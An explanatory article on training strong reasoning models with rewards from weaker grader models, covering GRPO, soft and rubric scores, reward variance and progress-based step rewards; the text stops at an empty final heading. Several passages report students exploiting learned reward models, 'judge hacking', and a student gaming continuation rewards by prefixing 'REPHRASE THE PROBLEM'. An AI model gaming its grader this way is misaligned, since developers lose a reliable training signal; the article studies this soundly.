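# Using a Weaker Model to Grade a Stronger Model's Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning

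## The set-up: a new model trained on scores from an older one

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, programming and similar work. The model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the *reward*, often comes from a short program that compares the model's answer with a *reference answer* that the developer already knows to be correct. The developer can also take the reward from another language model, including one that is older and less capable than the model in training. The *student* is the stronger model in training, and the *grader* is the older or weaker model whose output becomes the student's reward. It isn't obvious that this grading should work, since the student may already solve problems that the grader can't.

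The students are *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning, sometimes thousands of words of it, before giving a final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early and unusually simple example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers instructed the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked fields, then rewarded it for a correct answer and for keeping to the format. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

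Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. Sampling repeatedly from the same policy can produce different responses to the same question, and training shifts the probabilities towards the better ones.

### One training step

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy should expect to do. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of several attempts at the same question instead. One step runs as follows:

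1. Sample a group of responses to one question. Guo and colleagues sampled 16.
2. Give each response *i* a reward *r*ᵢ.
3. Compute the response's advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Change the model's parameters so that the tokens of responses with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to *A*ᵢ.

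Clipping and a penalty keep changes to the model small. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and the penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

For example, the student might produce four responses to the problem 17 × 24, whose answer is 408. The table shows the reward each response gets, first from a program that has the reference answer and then from a fallible grader that doesn't.

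| Response | Reasoning | Final answer | Reward, program | Advantage | Reward, grader | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; add | 408 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; add | 398 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| C | 17 × 25 = 425; take away 24 | 401 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; add | 408 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |

When the program scores the responses, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The grader misses the error in C, which subtracts 24 instead of 17. Three responses therefore earn 1, the mean rises to 0.75, and C's faulty method is reinforced exactly as much as A's sound one. B also gets a larger penalty than it did with the program. GRPO reinforces any response that scores above the group's average, and these scores are its only information about which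 responses are correct.

When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no signal, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains. This is a real problem with pass-or-fail checks. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, says the developers discarded 35–49% of the groups scored by a binary checker because all the responses in them passed or all failed. They kept every group scored by a model judge, but that doesn't show the judge's marks were informative, because groups with random marks would have been kept too.

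### Why use a model as the grader

One reason to grade with a model, even though a program with the right answer is much safer, is that many tasks have no reference answer. Nobody has a program that recognises a good essay, for example. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates symbolic verifiers (answer checkers, compilers, unit tests, proof checkers) from learned verifiers, which are models, and from hybrids that run the tests first and then use a model to judge style or safety. Symbolic verifiers are dependable where they exist, but *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) criticises reliance on them for confining this kind of training to areas like mathematics and code.

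The Indian-language model's developers ran into this limit and trained a judge to get past it, starting from a 26-billion-parameter model. The judge reads two responses, reasons about them, and returns helpfulness scores and a ranking. Training against the judge reduced the share of outputs in the right script from 98.6% to 24.5% when the output should have been in English, and the model often just copied the Indic source text.

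The other reason applies even when a reference answer exists. An *outcome reward* scores the whole response once, at the end. GRPO then spreads that score over every token, so, as *FIPO* (2026) points out, each step gets the same credit regardless of its contribution. Under the program's rewards in the table, response D's "17 × 4 = 58" earns the same credit as A's "17 × 4 = 68" because D contains two errors that happen to cancel. Response B's first step is correct but loses credit. Averaging over many samples partly corrects this, since bad steps lead to right answers less often than good ones do. But on hard problems, where nearly every attempt fails, the rewards may all be the same, which leaves nothing to average. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to fix this limitation.

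Lucky answers like D occur in practice. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers compared sources of supervision on competition mathematics and found that having a large reward model judge whole solutions was noticeably more effective than checking the final answer. They attributed this to the check passing solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, though they suspected that their dataset exaggerated the problem.

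There is also evidence that training on outcome rewards can leave a model's reasoning with little effect on its answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much its prediction of the answer changed. If the answer hardly depends on where the cut falls, the model had effectively settled on it before writing the reasoning. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 puzzle-like tasks. Training generally improved accuracy, but on 19 of the tasks the answer came to depend less on the reasoning, and on 18 that dependence ended close to zero. Where the reasoning ended up uninformative and had little effect on the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The result shows that a correct answer is weak evidence about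 the reasoning before it, though the models were small and many of the tasks evidently didn't need reasoning, so we can't conclude that reasoning has little effect on answers in general.

A *process reward* addresses this by scoring each step separately. DeepSeekMath uses a reward model to give a score at the end of each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that token onwards. These scores are hard to obtain because paying people to label steps is expensive and a reference answer covers only the last line.

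### A verdict or a continuation

An older model can help with either problem, but the two jobs are quite different.

For a *verdict*, the developer shows the grader a question and a response and asks whether the response is right. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt, in which the grader must act as an impartial judge, look for mistakes, explain its thinking, and finish by labelling the response correct or incorrect. The grader sees no reference answer. Verdicts can also be marks or preferences, and a grader can give them on single steps as well as on whole responses.

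DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was already trained partly on the judgments of an older model, DeepSeek-V3. For general requests with no checkable answer, Guo and colleagues had V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled. They kept 66,000 pairs on which its preference was clear and trained a reward model on them, which then scored R1's responses. For reasoning tasks they used only rule-based rewards, because they had seen models learn to exploit neural reward models during large-scale training. They also limited the preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

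For a *continuation*, the developer cuts off the student's reasoning at some point and has the older model write the rest many times, rather than asking it to judge the reasoning. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and the share that match becomes the score for the student's partial reasoning. An older model used this way is called a *completion policy*; *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls it a "prover policy". Suppose the older model reaches the correct answer eight times in ten from B's first step, and once in ten after "17 × 4 = 58". The drop shows where the error is. *Rewarding Progress* rewards the change in score across a step as progress.

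The older model's mistakes therefore have different effects in the two jobs. When it grades, its verdict replaces the reference answer. If it marks 401 as the correct answer to 17 × 24, the student is rewarded for answering 401, and more training reinforces the error. When it continues partial solutions so that their steps can be credited, its continuations are normally checked against a reference answer. A model that is bad at arithmetic will fail more often, which can shrink or erase the differences in score between good and bad steps, but no continuation ending in 401 will count as a success.

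Continuation doesn't extend training to tasks without reference answers. A model could judge the continuations as well, but that would bring back the risks of relying on a model's verdict. The related methods that *DARL* (2026) builds on skip the sampling and measure how probable the student itself finds the reference answer after its reasoning. They don't need a program that can recognise a correct answer in any wording, but they still need a reference answer.

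### What "weaker" means

People call a grader weaker than its student in at least three senses: it may have fewer parameters, solve fewer problems on its own, or be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The third sense is the one that matters for a verdict, but evidence about one sense is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models and better solvers were generally more accurate at judging answers. Larger models were better at accepting correct answers, but their rate of accepting wrong ones was erratic and often rose with size. Strong solvers were especially prone to accept wrong answers that they or closely related models had written.

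A case from Zhou and colleagues shows that a larger model can be a poor judge of a smaller one's answers. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a newer model with less than half the judge's parameters. A grader's skill therefore varies with the model whose answers it judges. Strong models make fewer of the arithmetic slips and self-contradictions that make an error easy to spot.

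The gap can also favour the smaller model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller models came within about 10% of frontier models at judging proofs, although the frontier models were better at solving problems. With an ensemble of prompts aimed at the smaller models' typical mistakes, Qwen3.5-35B performed on par with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts didn't change the model's size or training, so a model that seems weak at judging may sometimes just be badly prompted.

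*Blind Spots* (2026) reports the reverse pattern on command-line tasks, in small models that can produce working solutions but are poor at picking them out. On one benchmark, choosing at random among 32 of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts gave a pass rate of 42.0%. Letting the model choose raised the rate to 54.2%, only 28% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence that judging is easier than solving. Three strong models judged the steps of their own proofs, and the share they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This is an easy test to pass, though, because a judge that approved every step would be right about every correctly written step, and so would already match the share written correctly.

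The gap in strength between the two models also changes during a run. Setlur and colleagues note that their completion policies, which stayed fixed, fell behind the improving student within a few updates, but the training gains continued. The DeepSeekMath team worried that an old learned reward model might no longer be good enough for the current student, and experimented with retraining it on fresh samples as the student changed.

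### Distillation and self-rewarding

Two better-known methods also use one model to teach another. In *distillation*, the student learns to reproduce text that a teacher wrote. Guo and colleagues used it to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. It suits a strong teacher and a weak student, and Setlur and colleagues observe that the teacher's performance usually sets a ceiling on the student's. With a grader, the student writes every response itself and receives only a score, so a weaker grader doesn't automatically impose that ceiling. Whether the scores are good enough to get the student past it is a separate question, closely related to research on training strong models with weak labels.

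In *self-rewarding*, the student and the grader are the same model. This avoids the gap in ability, but a model tends to have the same blind spots when judging as when solving. When Lu and colleagues used models to filter candidate answers, self-judging gave the smallest improvement and judging across model families gave the largest. They measured answer selection, not training, so the finding applies to training only by analogy. Setlur and colleagues show that if the student serves as its own completion policy, adding its progress scores gives the same policy-gradient update as the outcome reward alone. The scores can add something only if a separate model writes the continuations, though that model doesn't have to be stronger.

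## Asking the older model for a verdict

The developer has to turn the grader's verdict into a number before reinforcement learning can use it, and how they do this can matter as much as which grader they choose.

### From a reply to a reward

In the simplest version, the grader is instructed to end its reply with 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. A program then extracts the digit and returns it as the reward.

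A developer can also skip the written reply and read the grader's probabilities. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure that amounts to this:

1. Tell the grader to answer Yes or No, and end the prompt just before the reply.
2. Run the grader once and read its *logits* for "Yes" and "No". A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, before it converts the scores into probabilities.
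3. Subtract: Δ = logit(Yes) − logit(No). This equals log P(Yes) − log P(No), because the conversion shifts both logits by the same amount.
4. Turn the margin into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). Equal logits give 0.5.

The developer can use *p* as the reward or round it to a yes or no, but rounding loses information. Suppose a grader produces the invented margins below for the four attempts at 17 × 24 from the previous section.

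| Response | Margin Δ | Score *p* | Advantage from *p* | Advantage from yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, 408 | 3 | 0.95 | +0.86 | +0.58 |
| B: wrong, 398 | −2 | 0.12 | −1.68 | −1.73 |
| C: wrong, 401 | 1 | 0.73 | +0.18 | +0.58 |
| D: two errors that cancel, 408 | 2 | 0.88 | +0.64 | +0.58 |

The grader still wrongly leans towards Yes for C, but the margin is small, and the soft score reinforces C's faulty method much less than A's method.

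A grader is *calibrated* if about 73% of the answers it scores at 0.73 are correct. Nothing in the procedure guarantees this, so a developer has to check by comparing the grader's scores with labelled answers. The developer can also use those labels to move the cut-off for a Yes away from 0.5. Some miscalibration doesn't affect GRPO. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, a grader that scores every response 0.1 too high produces the same advantages as one that doesn't. Overconfidence is worse because the sigmoid flattens large margins. Margins of 6 and 9 become 0.998 and 0.9999, so two answers that the grader had clearly separated get almost the same reward.

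A small model's reply may also fail to reflect what the model has computed. When Qwen3-1.7B judged science answers, its agreement with reference labels (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.443 for written verdicts and 0.449 for the Yes/No margin. Xie and colleagues then left the model unchanged and trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to predict the verdict from the model's internal activations. The probe's agreement was 0.835. Some of that improvement comes from the training labels, since GPT-4o supplied both those and the test labels. But the labels don't explain all of it, because fine-tuning the whole model on GPT-4o's labels raised the agreement of its written verdicts to only 0.708.

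### Marks, preferences and rubrics

Having the grader give marks from 0 to 10 requires changing only its instruction, and the program then divides each mark by ten. This lets the grader give partial credit, although a 7 on one question may not mean the same as a 7 on another.

A *pairwise preference* avoids that problem, because the grader only picks the better of two responses. The developer then has to convert these preferences into scores, either by counting each response's wins within its group or by training a reward model on many preferences, as DeepSeek did with preferences from V3. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score *s* and sets the probability that response *a* beats response *b* to σ(*s*ₐ − *s*_b), where σ is the same sigmoid. Comparing every pair of *k* responses takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 calls to the grader, which is 6 for a group of four and 120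 for a group of 16, the size used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the particular question. The grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted average

*R* = Σ *w*ⱼ*p*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j* and *p*ⱼ is the grader's yes/no verdict or soft score on it. Xie and colleagues give the example of a physics question that asks for the mean time between collisions in a gas. The response uses the right formula, substitutes the numbers correctly and keeps the units straight, but it uses the most probable velocity where it should have used the average. GPT-4o passed it on six of seven criteria, for a score of 0.773. A single verdict on the final answer would have given it 0, the same as nonsense.

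### Grading what the grader can't produce

All of this assumes that the grader's judgement is worth something, even on problems it can't solve. The argument for that has three premises:

1. For this task, checking an answer is easier than finding one.
2. This particular grader checks better than it solves.
3. The student's answers stay within the range where the grader's checks work.

These are claims about the task, the grader and the student respectively, so none of them follows from the others.

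Sudoku fits the argument well. A grader can check a finished grid without knowing how to solve the puzzle, by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the original clues are unchanged. Every wrong grid breaks one of these rules, so a better student can't write a wrong grid that is much harder to check. Lu and colleagues found the expected pattern when they measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Gains were higher for Sudoku, 3SAT (a logic puzzle) and two sets of mathematics problems than for questions of factual recall, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

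Factorisation is also easier to check than to solve. Anyone who can multiply can check that 8,051 = 83 × 97, but finding the factors takes longer, and enormously longer for numbers hundreds of digits long. A language model that multiplies long numbers in its written reasoning will sometimes make mistakes, and if the question asks for prime factors, it also has to test whether they are prime. A short program can do both without error, and another can check sudoku grids. This is a problem for the argument, because the tasks where checking is most clearly easier than solving often don't need a model as the grader.

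Suppose a 100-step proof swaps a limit and an infinite sum partway through without showing that the swap is allowed. A reader can notice this without being able to invent the proof, so checking may still be easier than solving. But the reader has to know when such swaps are legitimate, and deciding whether the gap is fatal can mean doing the missing mathematics. The grader also has to be right many times in a row. If it wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently, it will pass a flawless 100-step proof only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A more lenient grader would pass more sound proofs, but also more proofs with gaps. Actual results are better than this calculation suggests. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, smaller models came close to frontier models at judging proofs. But those results are for a fixed set of proofs, and a student in training can start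 writing different ones.

Some evidence suggests that newer models have a smaller gap between checking and solving, at least on their own answers. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The newer families gained almost nothing from judging their own work in a separate round, perhaps because they had already checked it while solving.

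The similarity between models from the same family is a problem for a developer who uses last year's model to grade this year's. Lu and colleagues measured how similar models' solutions were and found that the more the grader's solutions resembled those of the model it was grading, the more often it accepted wrong answers.

The premise about the student's answers is the hardest to ensure. A grader can get much worse at catching errors as the student improves. Zhou and colleagues' judge caught most of a small model's mathematical errors but few of a stronger model's. Using a larger grader doesn't reliably help, since they found no benefit from larger ones on strong models' answers, or on problems that were very easy or very hard. Training also makes the premise less likely to hold, because it rewards whatever the grader accepts, including errors the grader misses (judge hacking).

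### Accurate judges that teach badly

Several experiments from 2026 found that a more accurate grader did not produce a better student. This is unexpected if the grader's verdicts carry the training signal.

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to write both answers and rubrics. A separate judge, which stayed fixed during training, applied the rubrics. Training alternated between the two jobs every 50 steps. A rubric earned more reward the wider the gap it produced between the judge's scores for a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the main version, the preferred answer came from the current model and the rejected one from an earlier checkpoint. The table shows the results for judges of different sizes.

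| Judge | Student's average on 12 benchmarks | Judge's accuracy at picking the better response (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9% | 22.1% |
| 1.7B | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| 4B | 66.5% | 61.6% |
| 8B | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| 14B | 69.0% | 67.6% |
| 32B | 67.7% | 66.5% |

The 1.7B judge trained the best student, but this is weak evidence that small judges are better. The 14B judge almost tied with it, and two programming benchmarks account for about 2 of the 2.8 points between the students of the 1.7B and 4B judges. There is stronger evidence that large improvements in judging accuracy did not visibly improve the student. A conventional reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, but its student averaged 59.7%, the lowest of any method in the comparison.

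Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, had already offered a theory of how this can happen. They define a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. They define its *reward variance* on a question as

Var = ½ E[(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))²],

where *y* and *y*′ are two responses drawn independently from the student. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them. A grader that gives four answers 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504, in the right order, has perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

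Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes training slow. If *V* is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to *V*^(−1/3). Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. Because of how language models turn logits into probabilities, the gradient that drives learning almost vanishes when likely responses earn nearly equal rewards. The higher derivatives also shrink, so the gradient can't recover quickly.

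A further theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that teaches arbitrarily slowly compared with another whose accuracy is at most 2/*N*, where *N* is the number of possible responses. For example, a reward model that ranks one good answer above all the others but gets every remaining pair wrong has an accuracy of exactly 2/*N*, yet it can still push the student firmly towards the good answer.

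The variance in a grader's scores depends on the student as well as the grader. A grader that separated one model's good answers from its bad ones may give all of another model's answers the same high mark, so a developer can't certify a grader once and reuse it for every later student.

The theory is limited because its proofs assume exact gradients, and its comparison between accurate and inaccurate graders uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every whole response. Razin and colleagues also report supporting experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, including cases where training on a proxy reward worked better than training on the true reward because the proxy's variance was higher. Although variance affects how fast the student learns, accuracy still affects whether it learns the right thing, so random marks teach it nothing despite their high variance.

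### Testing the explanation

Xie and colleagues proposed the same explanation for their results. They trained a 4B student on science questions with GRPO, varying only the judge, and had GPT-4o score the final answers against rubrics. The untrained student scored 0.232. They also measured the spread of rewards for three of the judges.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Student's final score | Standard deviation of rewards within a group |
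|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | – |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.032 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | – |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.0005 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.102 |

The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o better than the other probes did, but it trained the worst student. Its scores were *saturated*. In all eight groups that Xie and colleagues examined, every response scored above 0.95. GRPO learns from score differences within a group, and here there were no real differences to learn from.

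The evidence for this plausible explanation is thin. Xie and colleagues took these measurements at step 800, the same checkpoint they used for the final comparison, so the scores might be flat because the student had learned to score well on the probe. One response from that student contained repeated fragments of chat formatting and got zero from GPT-4o. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales tiny differences back up to normal size. Unless the software adds a constant to prevent this, near-ties train the student on noise instead of having no effect.

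The 1.7B probe also beat the 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts, 0.643 to 0.594. Saturation can't explain this result either, because the judge's rewards were about three times as spread out as the probe's. The judge was also less accurate than the probe on fixed answers, so this isn't a case of a more accurate grader producing a worse model. The probe had learned from GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o also graded the final test. With one training seed and overlapping confidence intervals (0.573–0.708 for the probe and 0.523–0.662 for the judge), even the ranking is uncertain. The difference in computing time is much clearer, as the judge used 10.7 times as much for judging.

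A better test keeps the judge the same and changes only how finely it can score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small students on medical and scientific questions, with eight responses per group. The judges either answered True or False on each criterion or gave it a mark from 0 to 10. Marks reduced the share of tied responses in all eight settings and produced the better student in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, marks produced the better student in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made that judge less accurate in all four of its settings. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, they did so in only three of eight, so finer marks don't help much if the judge can't use them well. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the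 final scores.

The same experiments also link more ties to worse training results. Having the judge check all the criteria in one call takes less compute than checking them separately, but it produced more ties in 7 of 8 settings and a better student in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made the weaker judge more lenient, mostly on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Asking for the verdict before the explanation worked best in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a poor explanation can worsen a weak judge's verdict. That would explain why giving the verdict first beat explaining first, but not why it beat giving no explanation, since an explanation written afterwards can't change the verdict.

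### Who writes the criteria

Li and colleagues suggest a different reason for the EvoLM result. Larger judges may be able to work with vague criteria, which puts less pressure on the rubric writer to be precise. With a 1.7B judge, vague criteria fail to separate good answers from bad, so training favours criteria that are easy to apply. In one mathematics problem, the rubric gave the expected answer, a maximum area of 144 for a perimeter of 48, so the judge had to look for a number instead of following an argument. This makes a weak judge usable, but the 8B student supplied the number, and if that number had been wrong, the judge would have rewarded the wrong answer.

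In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) deliberately build rubrics of this kind. A judge can check whether a response attributes the expansion of freezing water to hydrogen bonding just by reading it, but has to know the science to check whether the explanation is scientifically accurate. Four judges agreed with a reference judge more closely on criteria that contained the answer than on criteria that didn't. The average Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.72 for the first group and 0.61 for the second, although the second group had only 59 examples.

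With criteria like these, the size of the judge made little difference. A 32B student scored 68.6 on hard prompts from the ArenaHard benchmark before reinforcement learning. After training, it scored 71.9 with a 32B judge, 71.2 with a 235B judge and 70.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was also the evaluator, but the student trained with it showed no advantage. The judges did make different kinds of errors. In a check of 100 verdicts against human labels, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 and wrongly failed none, while Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. Wrong passes can erase the score differences within a group when most of its answers are good, and wrong failures can do the same when most are bad.

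Bad criteria can give every response the same score, whichever model is the judge. When an automatic rewriter narrowed a question about safe testosterone levels by citing a specific medical guideline, all four sampled responses failed all six criteria. A version of the question built around an athlete's test results led to 13 criteria, 10 of which separated the responses. *QUBRIC* also keeps only question–rubric pairs for which the student's initial pass rate is between 20% and 50%, and leaving out that filter lowered the score on the hard prompts by 6.8 points.

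In *QUBRIC*, the 235B model wrote the criteria by comparing the student's answers with those of stronger teachers, and the 32B judge applied those criteria. In EvoLM, the student wrote the criteria. Neither experiment shows that an older, weaker model can both write good criteria for a stronger student and apply them, which a developer with no better model available would need.

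## Letting the older model finish the reasoning

An older model can also grade as a completion policy, by finishing the student's partial reasoning many times instead of judging it.

### Continuation value and progress

Setlur and colleagues treat each line of a response as one step. Let *s* be the question plus the steps written so far, *a* the next step, and μ the completion policy. They define three quantities:

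- *Q*^μ(*s*, *a*) is the chance that μ reaches the correct answer if it continues after step *a*. This is the continuation value after the step.
- *V*^μ(*s*) is the chance that μ reaches the correct answer from *s*, before step *a*.
- *A*^μ(*s*, *a*) = *Q*^μ(*s*, *a*) − *V*^μ(*s*) is the step's progress.

The student, π, has its own versions of all three, which describe what happens when the student does the continuing.

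The table applies these definitions to two of the earlier attempts at 17 × 24, with invented continuation values. Response A is sound, and response D makes two errors that cancel.

| Point in the response | A: value | A: progress | D: value | D: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | – |
| After 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| After 17 × 4 = 68 (A) or 58 (D) | 0.95 | +0.15 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
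| After the final answer, 408 | 1.00 | +0.05 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

An outcome reward gives the two responses the same score. Progress penalises D's false multiplication, but it also gives D's second error +0.90, more than any sound step earns, because that error happens to restore the correct answer. So progress measures whether a step helped, which can differ from whether it was correct. Setlur and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer.

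The progress scores for each response add up to +0.30, which is the final result (1) minus the starting chance (0.70). Every correct response to this question has the same total, however long it is, so harmless extra lines earn nothing. Extra lines can earn reward if the developer rewards the continuation value itself. When Setlur and colleagues tried that, the student learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A completion policy can still solve a problem after it has been restated, so the line had a high value even though it made no progress. The student kept using it and didn't learn the better strategy of solving the problem.

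The fixed total also restricts how a developer can use progress scores. Suppose each step got credit for all the progress from that point to the end of the response, in the way DeepSeekMath adds up its step scores. The sum would be the final result minus *V*^μ(*s*). But *V*^μ(*s*) was settled before the student chose the step, so subtracting it can't favour one choice over another, and on average the student would learn only what the outcome reward teaches. Setlur and colleagues therefore credit each step with its own progress and nothing later. The effective reward for a step is

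*Q*^π(*s*, *a*) + α*A*^μ(*s*, *a*).

The first term, the outcome part, is the student's own chance of success after the step. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates this chance from whether the attempt succeeded. The number α sets the weight on progress. Setlur and colleagues used 5 for a student with 2 billion parameters and 3 for one with 9 billion, though most values between 0.5 and 6 improved on the outcome reward alone.

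### Training on progress

Setlur and colleagues do most of the sampling before the student's training begins, and train another model to predict the results:

1. Have μ write solutions to questions with known answers, and cut each solution after every step.
2. From each cut, have μ write 20 new endings.
3. Check the final answers with a program. The share that match the reference answer estimates the continuation value at that cut.
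4. Train a model to predict this share from the partial solution alone.
5. During reinforcement learning, run the trained model before and after each step of the student's response. The difference between the two predictions is the step's progress.
6. Add α times the progress to the outcome reward, and update the student.

The trained predictor is called a *process advantage verifier*. It needs a lot of data because 20 endings give only a rough estimate. If the true chance is 0.5, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.11, and the difference between two such estimates by about 0.16. Many steps change the chance by less than that. The predictor can average out much of this noise by learning from many examples. Setlur and colleagues collected over 300,000 partial solutions for each model, or about six million endings at 20 apiece. They also sampled more heavily around the first step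 after which μ never reaches a correct answer, because the useful contrasts occur there.

Using a predictor brings back some of the risks of a learned grader. The predictor is trained on solutions that μ wrote but has to score the student's, which may look quite different as the student trains. *VeriGate* warns that learned step scorers can be biased and miscalibrated, and that a student can exploit them. The developer can avoid these risks by sampling fresh endings from μ during training, but Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that this made each training iteration about five times slower.

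### Choosing the completion policy

The student's own progress scores add nothing to the outcome reward. Setting μ = π in the formula makes the reward for a step *Q*^π + α(*Q*^π − *V*^π). Since *V*^π is the same for every step the student might take next, it drops out on average, leaving (1 + α)*Q*^π, the outcome term with a larger weight.

A very strong completion policy can recover from almost any mistake. After "17 × 4 = 58" it may recheck the multiplication and still answer 408, so the continuation value stays near 1 and the bad step is barely penalized. A very weak policy fails no matter what the student has written, so the value stays near 0 even after a good step. In both cases *A*^μ is close to zero nearly everywhere, and the student effectively learns only from outcomes.

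Setlur and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy task in which the student must produce a hidden run of five symbols somewhere in a sequence of ten. A single number set the strength of the completion policy. The student started by imitating a policy of strength 5. With a completion policy of strength 10, it reached perfect accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Only completion policies with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. All of these were stronger than the initial student, so the results support choosing a completion policy of moderate strength, but they don't show that one weaker than the student can help.

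The argument for weaker ones comes from a theorem. For a small update with α = 1, Setlur and colleagues state that the student's expected improvement is at least proportional to

Var(*A*^μ) + E[*A*^μ*A*^π],

averaged over the points the reasoning can reach, with the variance and expectation taken over the student's possible next steps. The first term is large when μ's success depends heavily on which step the student takes. The second is positive when the two models agree about which steps are better and negative when they disagree. Neither term requires μ to be good at the task, and Setlur and colleagues conclude that a weak completion policy can improve a stronger student. They call policies that separate the student's steps well, without disagreeing with it too much, *complementary*.

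The variance term can't be right in general. Suppose a student solves a problem almost every time, whichever of two notations it uses, while an older model succeeds 70% of the time after one and 30% after the other. The variance is large and the second term is about zero, so the formula predicts a large improvement when the student has almost no room to improve. The error comes from a reversed subtraction in the proof. Working out the effect of a small update directly gives Var(*A*^π) + E[*A*^μ*A*^π] instead. The first term is the outcome reward's contribution, and the second is the completion policy's entire contribution. A wide spread in μ's scores therefore helps only if μ and the student tend to agree about which steps are better.

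Training can favour the wrong step when the two models do better after different steps. Say the student succeeds 90% of the time after a compact algebraic step and 80% after a longer arithmetical one, while the older model succeeds 20% of the time after the algebraic step and 70% after the arithmetical one. If the older model's chance of success before either step was 0.45 and α is 3, the algebraic step scores 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 and the arithmetical step scores 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55. Training would push the student towards the arithmetical step, although the student succeeds more often after the algebraic one.

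### The best-of-K case

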